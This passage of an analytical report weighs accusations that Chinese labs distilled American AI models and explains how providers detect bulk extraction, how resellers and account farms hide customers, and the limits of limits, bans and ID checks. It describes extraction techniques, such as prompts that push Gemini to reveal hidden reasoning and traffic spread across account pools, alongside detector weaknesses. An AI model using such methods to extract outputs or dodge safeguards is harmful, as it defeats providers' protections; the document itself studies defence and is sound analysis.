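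OpenAI accepted in the memo that distillation has legitimate uses. It objected to using its outputs "to create imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. This objection is narrower than the contract ban, which covers any competing model. A start-up that trained a weak chatbot on ChatGPT's replies would break the contract, but the objection in the memo would not apply to it.

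OpenAI's claim about routers isn't much evidence of distillation. OpenAI had blocked API traffic from China since July 2024, so any DeepSeek engineer who wanted to use an OpenAI model there, even to fix a bug, needed some way to hide the connection. Using a router to get around the block would still breach OpenAI's terms. A very large volume of traffic through the same routers would be stronger evidence of distillation, but the passages that Reuters, Bloomberg and the congressional witnesses quote don't include the volume of traffic, the number of accounts or any dates.

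The claim about code has a similar problem. APIs are built to be used by software, so nearly every business customer writes code to collect outputs "in programmatic ways". The accusation depends on the words "for distillation", and OpenAI hasn't explained how it knew what the code was for. The engineers might have asked one of OpenAI's models to help write it, or somebody at DeepSeek might have talked, but these are guesses. The sentence also refers to "U.S. AI models" in general, so it's unclear whether the code collected OpenAI's outputs or another company's.

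Press accounts differ on how certain OpenAI was. Reuters quotes OpenAI saying it has "observed" the accounts and "know[s]" about the code. Bloomberg's report, which ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*, is more cautious, attributing the claim about the accounts to an internal review that "suggests" it. OpenAI declined to comment on the memo, and neither DeepSeek nor High-Flyer immediately responded to requests for comment.

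By then the two sides were arguing about different periods. Bloomberg understood the memo as a warning about the training of R1's successor, and OpenAI wrote of "ongoing efforts". DeepSeek's answers in *Nature* concern the R1 of January 2025 and the V3 model it was built on. Those answers could be true even if DeepSeek's staff later did what OpenAI alleges. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, ignored the distinction when he responded to the memo by saying that Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

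OpenAI also had a stake in how the committee reacted. DeepSeek gives away models that compete with a paid OpenAI product, and OpenAI used the same memo to warn about censorship in DeepSeek's chatbot and about safeguards that disappear when someone copies a model. This stake doesn't make the accusation false, but it is a reason to want more evidence than a summary of an internal review.

### The case against the four links

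OpenAI claims that DeepSeek staff extracted reasoning from its models and used them to grade answers and process training data, but it has published no logs or sample requests. The claim is still quite likely to be true. Microsoft's researchers reportedly noticed the first episode and told OpenAI, and Anthropic later reported a DeepSeek campaign against Claude from its own logs. Just Security reads the February memo and Anthropic's report as corroborating each other. They do agree on the general pattern of behaviour, but they don't corroborate each other on how the original R1 was made. The innocent explanations for the queries are benchmarking and everyday programming, and DeepSeek certainly did some benchmarking with OpenAI's models.

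In January 2025, press reports described the people involved as possibly "linked to DeepSeek." By April, OpenAI's statement to the committee called them "DeepSeek employees." OpenAI presumably learned something in between, but it hasn't disclosed what. In the memo, it returned to the more cautious "accounts associated with" employees when discussing the routers, and kept "DeepSeek employees" when discussing the code. Even if the accounts did belong to employees, those employees might have used them for their own work without the company's knowledge, as some of xAI's staff reportedly did with Claude. That explanation is much less believable if the same employees were processing training data in bulk.

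OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek staff had used its models at several stages of preparing training data. DeepSeek denies the most important version of the claim, that R1 learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's public evidence is thin, consisting mostly of V3's tendency to call itself ChatGPT and the unnamed "models" in the January 2025 paper, and both have ordinary explanations. DeepSeek's evidence is a detailed method that other laboratories have partly reproduced. For the original R1, the public record slightly favours DeepSeek on whether it copied o1's reasoning. It doesn't settle whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to grade and clean data, which would be less serious but would still break OpenAI's terms.

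A few thousand borrowed answers would not have much reduced the computing DeepSeek used for V3's full training, which The Straits Times gives as 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Most of that computing goes on processing trillions of words of text. Distillation could have saved DeepSeek money on things the figure leaves out, such as failed experiments and expert-written examples. Some critics treat distillation as the explanation for DeepSeek's success. FDD argues that it undermines the company's claims of low costs and modest hardware, because other companies' stronger models may have sped up the training. DeepSeek also had legitimate help from Nvidia, which reportedly gave technical support for R1's design, according to records obtained by the House committee.

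Mahmood sees evidence of distillation's effect in the gap between Chinese and American models, which has been about seven months since 2023. He thinks independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a steady gap, whereas distillation naturally would. But any follower tends to show a steady gap. Chinese developers also read the same papers, copy ideas that have worked in rivals' products, and hire people who have seen how others do it, all of which take a few months. Mahmood concedes in the same testimony that it is hard to estimate how much distillation has accelerated Chinese AI.

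Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, is more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. She thought they probably benefit from it but that it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and she pointed out that public information doesn't show how large the benefit is. She explained that a company can't copy a whole model through distillation, though it may speed up or skip some stages of building its own. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in a joint report, finding that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That finding covers Chinese developers in general, so even if it were right, it would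 not establish how much R1 gained.

In September 2026, two months before that report, the NSA, CISA and the FBI asserted that DeepSeek had distilled American models to train both R1 and V3. Their claim could be strong evidence, since intelligence agencies can learn things about a foreign company that OpenAI can't, such as what its managers tell each other. But they didn't publish the intelligence behind it, and they may have relied partly on what the AI companies had told them. In that case, their agreement with OpenAI would not be independent evidence.

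GPT-5, which the advisory lists among the distilled models, was released too late to have been used in training the original R1 or the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released in March and May 2025. The advisory adds the agencies' authority to OpenAI's accusation about the original R1, but it adds no evidence that an outsider could check.

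## How providers spot bulk extraction in their own traffic

In February 2026, Google and Anthropic published reports, eleven days apart, that gave numbers and examples for the suspicious traffic they had seen. OpenAI had not done this for DeepSeek. The two reports are still the best public accounts of how a provider notices that somebody is collecting its model's outputs in bulk.

### What a provider can see

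For every request, a provider knows which account sent it, how the account pays, which network address it came from and when it arrived. It also has the prompt and the reply, unless it has agreed not to keep them. As with the data-analyst prompt, the provider can learn very little from a single request, so it has to compare requests within and across accounts.

| Pattern | Why distillation produces it | Who else produces it |
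|---|---|---|
| Heavy volume on a few skills | The developer wants the abilities its own model lacks | Software companies that use the model only for programming |
| The same prompt template, over and over | A script drops thousands of problems into one form of words | Almost any business that builds an app on the API |
| Requests for written-out reasoning | Reasoning traces teach a student more than bare answers | Teachers, auditors, anyone checking an answer |
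| Use around the clock | Scripts don't sleep | Customer-service software and overnight jobs |
| Accounts that act in step | One program shares the work among them | A company with several accounts of its own |

The indicators that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026 mostly concern how heavily customers use an account. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists constant use with no idle periods, new subscriptions that rapidly reach their maximum, and an unusual balance between subscription and API use. A subscription costs a fixed monthly fee, whereas API customers pay for what they use, so a distiller saves money by running subscriptions at full capacity. The agencies also tell providers to look for single subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company, and for sudden changes in the identifying details sent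 with requests. These are signs of abuse in general, so thirty colleagues sharing one subscription to save money would set off several of them without training a model.

Google recognised one campaign from the text of its prompts. Gemini models normally show users only a summary of their reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini show its full reasoning by including an instruction about which language to reason in. The questions covered a wide variety of tasks, so Google inferred that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

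Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and "lowered the risk of this particular attack", which doesn't rule out that a few traces got out. It didn't name a culprit, but it attributes such attempts in general to companies and researchers around the world, a much wider group than the Chinese laboratories in the other accusations.

### Anthropic's figures of February 2026

On 23 February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai developer MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Much of what they wanted was "agentic" ability, the ability to carry out a task in many steps using software tools.

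| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | What the prompts targeted | What stood out in the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading answers against checklists, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Identical patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Hundreds of accounts of several types |
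| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Agentic coding and use of tools | A sudden switch to a new Claude model |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a keen user could reach in a few weeks. But Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each must have sent at least 3,400 on average, while the other two companies' accounts averaged closer to 600. A limit on each account's use would therefore have hindered Moonshot much more than MiniMax. Another reason Moonshot's campaign was hard to spot, according to Anthropic, is that its accounts were of different types and didn't look like one operation.

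DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but Anthropic published the clearest signs of coordination for it. Anthropic interpreted the synchronised traffic as load balancing, in which a program spreads its work across many accounts to run faster and avoid drawing attention to any single account.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's extraction campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests central control, because thousands of unrelated customers would switch at different speeds. It is weaker evidence of purpose, since a business whose software always calls the newest model would switch just as fast.

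Anthropic didn't give dates for the campaigns or explain how it decided which exchanges to count. The counting method matters because one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

### Why a good detector still flags honest customers

Anthropic looks for distillation with tools that compare accounts and with classifiers, programs that sort requests into suspicious and ordinary. It has not published how these methods work. For any such detector, the share of accusations that are correct depends heavily on how rare distillers are.

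Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. (Only the 24,000 comes from Anthropic.)

- Fraudulent accounts flagged: 24,000 × 0.9 = 21,600
- Honest accounts flagged: 9,976,000 × 0.001 = 9,976
- Fraudulent share of all flagged accounts: 21,600 ÷ 31,576 ≈ 68%

The detector flags only one honest customer in a thousand, but almost a third of the accounts it flags belong to honest customers. If only 2,400 accounts were fraudulent, the share of correct flags would fall to about 18%.

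Anthropic may have a detector of roughly this quality. In October 2026 it claimed a false-positive rate below 0.1% and said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* attributes the rate to a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Neither report makes clear whether the rate is per account or per request. If it is per request, an honest customer who sends 2,000 requests a month might have one or two blocked, which is only a nuisance. If it is per account, a provider with 10 million honest customers might wrongly ban up to 10,000 of them.

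Appeals are the only public check on this, and a poor one. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 of those bans, or 3%. The figures cover bans of every kind and predate the October system. They also presumably leave out some honest customers who never appealed and include some dishonest ones who did.

A provider can make its accusations much more accurate by checking whether flagged accounts share a prompt template. Suppose 90% of the flagged fraudulent accounts, but only 1% of the flagged honest ones, send variations of a prompt that at least twenty other accounts also send. If the provider acts only on flagged accounts that share a template, it catches 19,440 fraudulent accounts and about 100 honest ones, so more than 99% of its accusations are correct.

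The 1% is the weak point in this calculation, because the honest customers whom a detector flags by mistake are not a random sample. Many were probably flagged for sending templated requests in bulk, and customers who do that are the ones who share templates with colleagues. If half of the wrongly flagged accounts share a template, the provider accuses nearly 5,000 honest customers, and the share of correct accusations drops to 80%.

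### Testing detectors on real conversations

Providers keep their own tests private, so the best public evidence comes from outside. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested detection methods on about a million real users' chatbot messages, mixed with artificial campaigns of 50 accounts, each no busier than a typical user. Methods that judged each account separately caught almost none of the campaigns. A method that looked for groups of accounts concentrating on the same subjects caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. In an earlier round of tests, almost all the accounts this method flagged belonged to the campaign. It flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so it gives investigators a good lead but not a full list of accounts to ban.

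The test was also easier than a provider's real task. Khilar's artificial accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts the detector monitored. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable, and in the invented example above only 0.24% of accounts are fraudulent. But Khilar deliberately left out payment and network data, which real providers have. If a provider had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts from such data, the method could find nearly all the rest, at least when Khilar gave it the campaign's size and an ideal threshold.

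Another approach is to compare whole stretches of traffic with past traffic, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) proposes. This can catch a campaign that has mixed its requests with other people's, but it doesn't identify the accounts responsible.

Timing can help with that. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, ignored the text and looked only at when each request arrived and when its answer finished. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends the next through another account. Each account is busy about a fifth of the time, and the number busy at any moment stays very close to eight. Forty unrelated customers who were each busy a fifth of the time would also average eight, but the number would wander, mostly between five and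 eleven. Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

R = (variance of the number of requests in progress across the group) ÷ (sum of the variances for each account)

For unrelated customers, R is about 1 because their traffic rises and falls independently. For the 40 shared accounts, it is close to 0 because whenever traffic from one account drops, traffic from another rises to replace it.

Khilar then supposed that another detection method had already identified a fifth of a campaign's accounts. Within 20 minutes, ranking by timing placed the remaining accounts above unrelated ones in 92% to 100% of comparisons, for several ways of dividing the work. But Khilar also included a legitimate company that spread one queue of jobs over ten of its own accounts, and it looked the same as a campaign. Providers can therefore use timing to detect that one program is running many accounts, but not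 to determine the program's purpose.

### Innocent look-alikes

Running a benchmark produces almost every pattern in the first table. A tester sends hundreds or thousands of problems through one template, all on one skill, often overnight and sometimes through several accounts. The group detector picks up coordinated interest in a subject, whatever the reason. When Khilar had small groups of ordinary accounts work through a standard set of school mathematics problems, they set off the detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did.

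Academic projects are even harder to classify, because some of them are distillation. A university team that builds a dataset from a model's replies sends the same sort of traffic as a commercial rival, and the Shanghai project that used o1 would have looked like a small distillation campaign. Anthropic reported in February that fraudulent accounts most often came through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened the checks for those programmes. The checks mainly affect the students and small companies that the programmes are meant to help.

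Large businesses can generate far more traffic than the smaller distillation campaigns did, and so can criminals with no interest in training a model. In September 2026, Anthropic described a China-based studio that used Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps. Its personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, averaging more per day than Anthropic counted in DeepSeek's whole campaign. The studio also used throwaway accounts, resellers and a fixed set of instructions for Claude, so a provider that looked only at volume, accounts and templates could mistake it for a distiller.

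Wrongly flagging a customer does more harm when the provider doesn't tell them. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security reports that they would also let providers move suspects to a weaker model without notice. In the worked example, almost 10,000 honest customers would then get worse answers and wouldn't know to complain. A benchmark tester among them might publish scores that were too low. The agencies say that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, but a provider can tell only the evaluators it knows about.

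### Whether the volumes matter

Some researchers doubt that the February campaigns were large enough to make much difference. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argued in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that 150,000 exchanges is a very small amount for training a language model. He expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and thought a small team had probably collected them without most of the company knowing.

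Lambert took the other two campaigns, by Moonshot and MiniMax, more seriously. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange (a token is a word or part of one), which comes to 150 to 400 billion tokens for the two combined, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. He thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model, though he still doubted that distillation was a crucial factor for these companies.

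The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed length of each exchange. At 1,000 tokens, which is plausible for a short question and answer, the total would be about 16 billion tokens. Exchanges in agentic work are much longer, but software often resends the earlier conversation with each new step, so the new text Claude wrote could be a small part of the total.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of their value. DeepSeek says R1's training started from just a few thousand written examples. In Khilar's tests, a very small student model gained about 10 percentage points on school mathematics after training on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs. That student had almost everything to learn, so a leading laboratory's model would gain less from the same data, but the result shows that a small, well-chosen set can have a large effect.

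How much the 150,000 exchanges could have helped DeepSeek depends on what they contained. If most were step-by-step solutions to hard problems, they would be plenty to start training a reasoning model. Politically cautious replies would do almost nothing for a model's abilities, and grades would help only as part of a larger training system. Anthropic counted all three in one total. Lambert's doubts about DeepSeek seem fair on the published evidence, but nobody outside the two companies can test them.

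He also raised two objections that don't depend on volume. Training on another model's outputs sometimes makes the student worse, so using them well is a research problem. And the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to learn mostly from its own attempts, which a teacher can't supply.

Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, more than nine times the February total for all three companies, and over 23 million to Moonshot in the same period. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. If those counts are right, the volume is not trivial, although Lambert's other objections still stand.

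### What the logs leave out

A provider can count only the campaigns it recognises. In October Anthropic claimed that its new safeguards had cut the reasoning that distillers extracted by 90% to 99%. It also said it had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, which a company would be unlikely to do without good reason. But the 90% to 99% figure presumably covers only the distillers Anthropic could see, so it would overstate the safeguards' success if others had found an unnoticed route.

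Some campaigns leave nothing unusual in the prompts. The requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed to Claude came from people with real problems, and Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of the same practice. Khilar argues that a monitor limited to prompts may be unable to distinguish such requests from those of other users. The provider then has to rely on timing, payments and other account data.

Each provider also sees only its own share of a campaign. A company that sent 100,000 requests to each of five American models might look like a modest customer to each provider. The agencies say Chinese companies split their work this way on purpose, and want model developers and cloud companies to compare query volumes and timing.

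Providers agree not to keep some customers' exchanges. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it let eligible customers use the model with zero data retention. Under this setting, as under SpaceXSI's similar one, the provider can't read past requests, so it can't check later whether 300 accounts were sending the same template. It can still run a classifier on each request as it passes through and, if it records request times, use a method like Khilar's, which needs no text. In its September report, Anthropic lists abuse of zero retention among the ways researchers at state-linked institutions got around its controls.

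Anthropic plans to replace this arrangement for business customers with a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic says this will be as private as zero retention and will still prevent misuse. It has not explained what would happen in a distillation dispute, where the accused customer would hold the records.

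## How resellers, proxies and account farms hide the customer

Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell their models in China, but customers there buy access to both companies' models through proxy services, which resell it and hide the real customer from the provider. People in the Chinese trade call these services transfer stations. Most of their customers want help with programming or research, so a laboratory collecting training data can buy from the same seller and look like another programmer.

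### Who sells access and who buys it

Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, gives the fullest account of the trade. A customer in Shenzhen, for example, connects their programming tool to a transfer station's server outside China. The server sends each request to Claude from one of the station's accounts and passes back the reply. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

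The transfer station usually gets its accounts from somebody else. Merchants register or acquire them in bulk, and other businesses supply foreign phone numbers and payment cards. An account farm is a large pool of accounts that one operator runs under false or borrowed identities. Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain, so when a provider shuts down one business, its suppliers and customers find another.

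Nobody has measured the size of the trade. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a Korean column, relays The Information's estimate that there are thousands to tens of thousands of resellers. Even the low end is far more than a few laboratories would need.

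Qian criticises the White House and Anthropic for treating proxies as something a few laboratories designed for distillation. The criticism is unfair to Anthropic, which said in February that laboratories were using commercial resellers with many unrelated customers.

Ordinary users buy from transfer stations because they want the models and have few other ways to get them. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 research projects from two 2024 conferences that used commercial models, and found that 21 had used at least one unofficial reseller. The paper then traced 17 such services through 187 papers, mostly by authors in places such as China. Zhang and colleagues don't treat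 this as misconduct in itself, since many of the researchers couldn't buy access any other way.

Low prices also attract customers. According to Qian, resellers usually charge about one yuan for a dollar's worth of Claude, which is 70–90% below the official price. Some collect introductory credits or split one flat-rate subscription among many people. Others use accounts that criminals opened with stolen cards, though Qian couldn't establish how common this is.

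Transfer stations are technically illegal in China, where AI services have to register with the government, but Qian reports that most of them escape punishment. 안, citing The Information, says the authorities had also largely tolerated Chinese AI companies' use of American models. But in September 2026 the Chinese internet regulator questioned all seven laboratories that Anthropic had accused, then narrowed its inquiry to DeepSeek and Moonshot. 안 suspects that the regulator was worried about Chinese police and surveillance data reaching American servers. Transfer stations also send their customers' data abroad, so the inquiry could eventually reach them.

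### What each layer takes from the provider

The resale trade removes, one at a time, the facts that a provider would know about a direct customer.

| Layer | What the provider sees | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| False or borrowed identities | Individuals and small companies with no link to each other | The customer's name |
| Servers abroad | Network addresses in, say, Singapore | The customer's location |
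| A pool of accounts | Many customers with modest use | One customer's total volume |
| Several customers on each account | A mixture of unrelated requests | Any one customer's purpose |
| Sale of saved conversations | Ordinary requests from ordinary users | That the buyer exists |

Mixing customers in one account can hide more than distillation. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an account that turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and one of them used it to draft a grant application for research on pox viruses. A limit or ban on the account would have applied to all of them.

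Proxy services sometimes use API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a model) stolen from legitimate companies, so the name on the account is the victim's. In one of the hacking cases in the same report, an attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks. Until the provider notices the theft, it sees a real customer using the model more than usual, and closing the account immediately would cut off the victim's access too.

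Some intermediaries are legitimate. Aggregators such as OpenRouter sell many companies' models through one interface, under open agreements with the providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that Chinese companies also send distillation requests through aggregators that automatically obscure details about the user. A provider can't block such an aggregator without also losing the honest customers who use it.

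### How little each account has to carry

Anthropic has published enough figures to roughly estimate each account's average daily traffic by dividing the number of exchanges by the number of accounts, and then by the number of days.

| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 857 |
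| Zhipu, cleaning reasoning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 282 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

The figures for the longer Alibaba campaign come from a letter Anthropic sent to US lawmakers in June, as summarised in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). That campaign's average is much lower than the peak partly because it includes quiet days, and presumably also because many of the 25,000 accounts were open for only some of the 45 days. The Zhipu figure assumes the 273 accounts carried all the traffic in that row.

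If Anthropic had limited each account to 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500, a serious obstacle. The limit would have missed Xiaomi, which could have sent about seven times as much as it did before reaching it, and Moonshot, which could have sent nearly 18 times as much. A limit of five a day would have caught both, but it would also have made Claude useless to honest programmers, whose tools may send dozens of requests for one task.

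A few accounts could have been much busier than these averages, and a limit would catch those. The accounts may also have carried requests from other customers of the same proxy service, which would count toward the limit too. But even if Moonshot's accounts had carried ten times as much traffic for other people as for Moonshot, each would have averaged only about 60 exchanges a day.

Spreading the traffic across so many accounts also makes bans less effective. If Anthropic had banned 100 of the accounts Moonshot was using, Moonshot would have lost less than 2% of its capacity. Qian says suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours of a ban, and 안 reports that some businesses specialise in replacing banned accounts within 24 hours. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters", because a new account takes the place of each one it bans.

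Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one by one. Even so, Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

Some of the accounts that Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic concludes that different companies often use the same proxy networks, which is probably right. But Anthropic then had to decide which company sent each exchange on a shared account, and its report doesn't explain how. The total for any one company is therefore less certain than the total for the network.

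### Whether customers get the model they paid for

Proxy services also hide the provider from the customer, so a dishonest seller can substitute a cheaper model. Zhang and colleagues tested three of their 17 services, though Qian and 안 both describe this as an audit of all 17. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API but only about 37% through the resellers. The team also ran a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models, on 24 combinations of reseller and model, and 11 failed. A failed fingerprint is good evidence of substitution, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove which model was running.

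In November 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results when they tested 20 services that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both for *What the Middleman Delivers*. They asked questions that the official model answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss. Seven of the ten cheap services gave noticeably different answers from the official model for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, that difference could be due to chance. When the team repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of service and model had changed from passing to failing or the reverse, so a single test is weak evidence of what a customer will get next month.

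Wu and colleagues also sent identical requests to the resellers and to the official APIs. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official count. The team could check its balance at one of the five, which had charged it for the extra tokens. The team tested only services with an English interface that took credit cards or PayPal, so the results may not hold for transfer stations that serve Chinese customers.

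Substitution is a nuisance to a programmer but a bigger problem for a distiller, who could end up training on the wrong model's outputs. Requests that a reseller sends to a cheaper model never reach Claude, so they don't appear in Anthropic's logs. A laboratory that kept honest records of what it bought could therefore count more "Claude" exchanges than Anthropic did.

### Buying the transcripts instead

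A laboratory can obtain a model's outputs without sending any queries. Every request sent via a transfer station passes through the operator's server, which can save the prompt and the reply. Some Chinese developers claim that operators offer cheap access mainly to attract customers and make their profit from the saved conversations.

Transcripts of programming work are particularly good training material because they can contain a real problem, the surrounding code, each step the model took and some indication of whether the user accepted the result. In May 2026, Qian found datasets of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face with no clear source, but she couldn't verify whether proxy operators were systematically selling their customers' conversations.

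Four months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of training on transcripts bought from data vendors. 안 writes that this supplied the missing proof, but that overstates what Anthropic published, since it named no vendor and released no transcripts. It described the sources as intermediaries "like third-party applications or routing services", which could include ordinary apps as well as transfer stations. Anthropic may still have had a good view of the data if, as it claims, SenseTime used Claude to build its distillation software.

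If the claim is true, none of the measures providers take against suspicious accounts would have stopped SenseTime from getting the data. The users whose conversations the vendors sold probably didn't know. Wu and colleagues point out that their tests couldn't detect whether a service stores conversations, because a service that stores them can still return good answers.

Anthropic says MiniMax, by contrast, set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic believes MiniMax created it to collect paying customers' conversations for training.

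The range of models on sale is weak evidence of that purpose. Chinese customers can easily buy Chinese models from the companies that make them, so a reseller in this market has little reason to stock them. MiniMax also had a reason unrelated to training to hide its ownership, since Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies. Still, it's odd for a company to promote its rivals' models through a shell company, and a model developer would obviously want to be able to save the conversations. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence that the conversations went into MiniMax's training data. 안 discloses that he helps MiniMax sell in Korea, and says he knows nothing about how it trains its models.

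Anyone who buys such transcripts also risks getting replies from a substituted model. A seller could secretly answer with Alibaba's Qwen and label the reply "Claude Opus". A student model trained on that data could pick up habits from a model its developers never meant to copy.

### Identity checks

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. If an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic bans it unless its holder passes the check. Passing shows that a real person held the account that day, but that person can then let a proxy service use it. Qian reports that agents travel to lower-income countries to recruit people to pass such checks, and that criminals also use AI to forge documents and faces.

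Qian cites a price from a similar black market, in which merchants sold iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. The scans were for Worldcoin, a project that uses them to prove people are human. If a verified Claude account also cost $30 and lasted ten days before Anthropic banned it, verification would add about 54 cents to each exchange at Moonshot's rate of about 56 exchanges per account over ten days. At Alibaba's peak rate of more than 8,500 exchanges per account over the same period, it would add about a third of a cent.

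Identity checks would therefore hinder distillers most where usage limits fail, and the two work better together. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day, each account could carry 1,000 exchanges in ten days, so the identity check would cost three cents per exchange. A company of Alibaba's size could probably afford that. But to reach 3 million exchanges a day, it would need 30,000 people willing to be verified, and another 30,000 every ten days. That would be very hard to arrange unless forged documents got through.

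Anthropic verifies the identity of only some users, and it has little reason to check an account that sends six exchanges a day. Qian mentions in her acknowledgements that she can still use Claude in mainland China without triggering the check. Checking everyone would close that gap, but it would exclude honest users who have no suitable document or don't want to give an AI company their passport and a selfie.

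The people agents recruit, most of whom have presumably never used Claude, may be harmed the most. Qian warns that criminals can reuse their faces to open fraudulent bank accounts, and that the recruits may then face the legal consequences.

### Shared blocklists and help from cloud companies

Because proxy networks often sell several companies' models, one provider's discovery can help the others. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. If suppliers replace accounts within a day, a shared list of accounts would soon be out of date. Payment details and server addresses are probably more useful, because several accounts may use the same ones.

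A shared list also spreads mistakes. Suppose Anthropic wrongly lists a small software company and OpenAI and Google use the same list. The company could lose three suppliers at once, and a successful appeal to Anthropic wouldn't necessarily restore the other two. Listing network addresses is especially risky because some proxy services route traffic through ordinary household connections. Blocking one of those addresses could lock out a family that knows nothing about the proxy.

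Cloud companies can help detect proxy networks because they also sell access to Claude, and the networks spread their traffic between cloud companies and Anthropic's own API. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that the companies compare records, but the comparison would have to include honest customers, at least until the companies knew which accounts were suspicious. Some businesses buy through a cloud company partly to limit who sees their data, and they could reasonably object.

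Another proposal makes it less useful to collect outputs through many accounts, without identifying anyone. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a method that makes replies to equivalent prompts vary less across accounts, without changing the range of replies any single account might receive. A distiller who asked the same question from 50 accounts would then collect fewer distinct answers than from 50 independent requests. The method would mainly disadvantage researchers who use many accounts for large evaluations, so the paper recommends giving them a separate, approved route. The method would do little against Moonshot's alleged relaying, in which the questions came from different customers and presumably varied widely.

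Uren expects government efforts to disrupt the resale trade to have little effect, because it is too profitable and the sellers will adapt to anything short of a general ban. He thinks penalties for particular companies are more promising, though he doubts the US would risk its wider relationship with China to impose them. Such penalties also depend on identifying the company behind the accounts.

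## How accounts were traced to named companies

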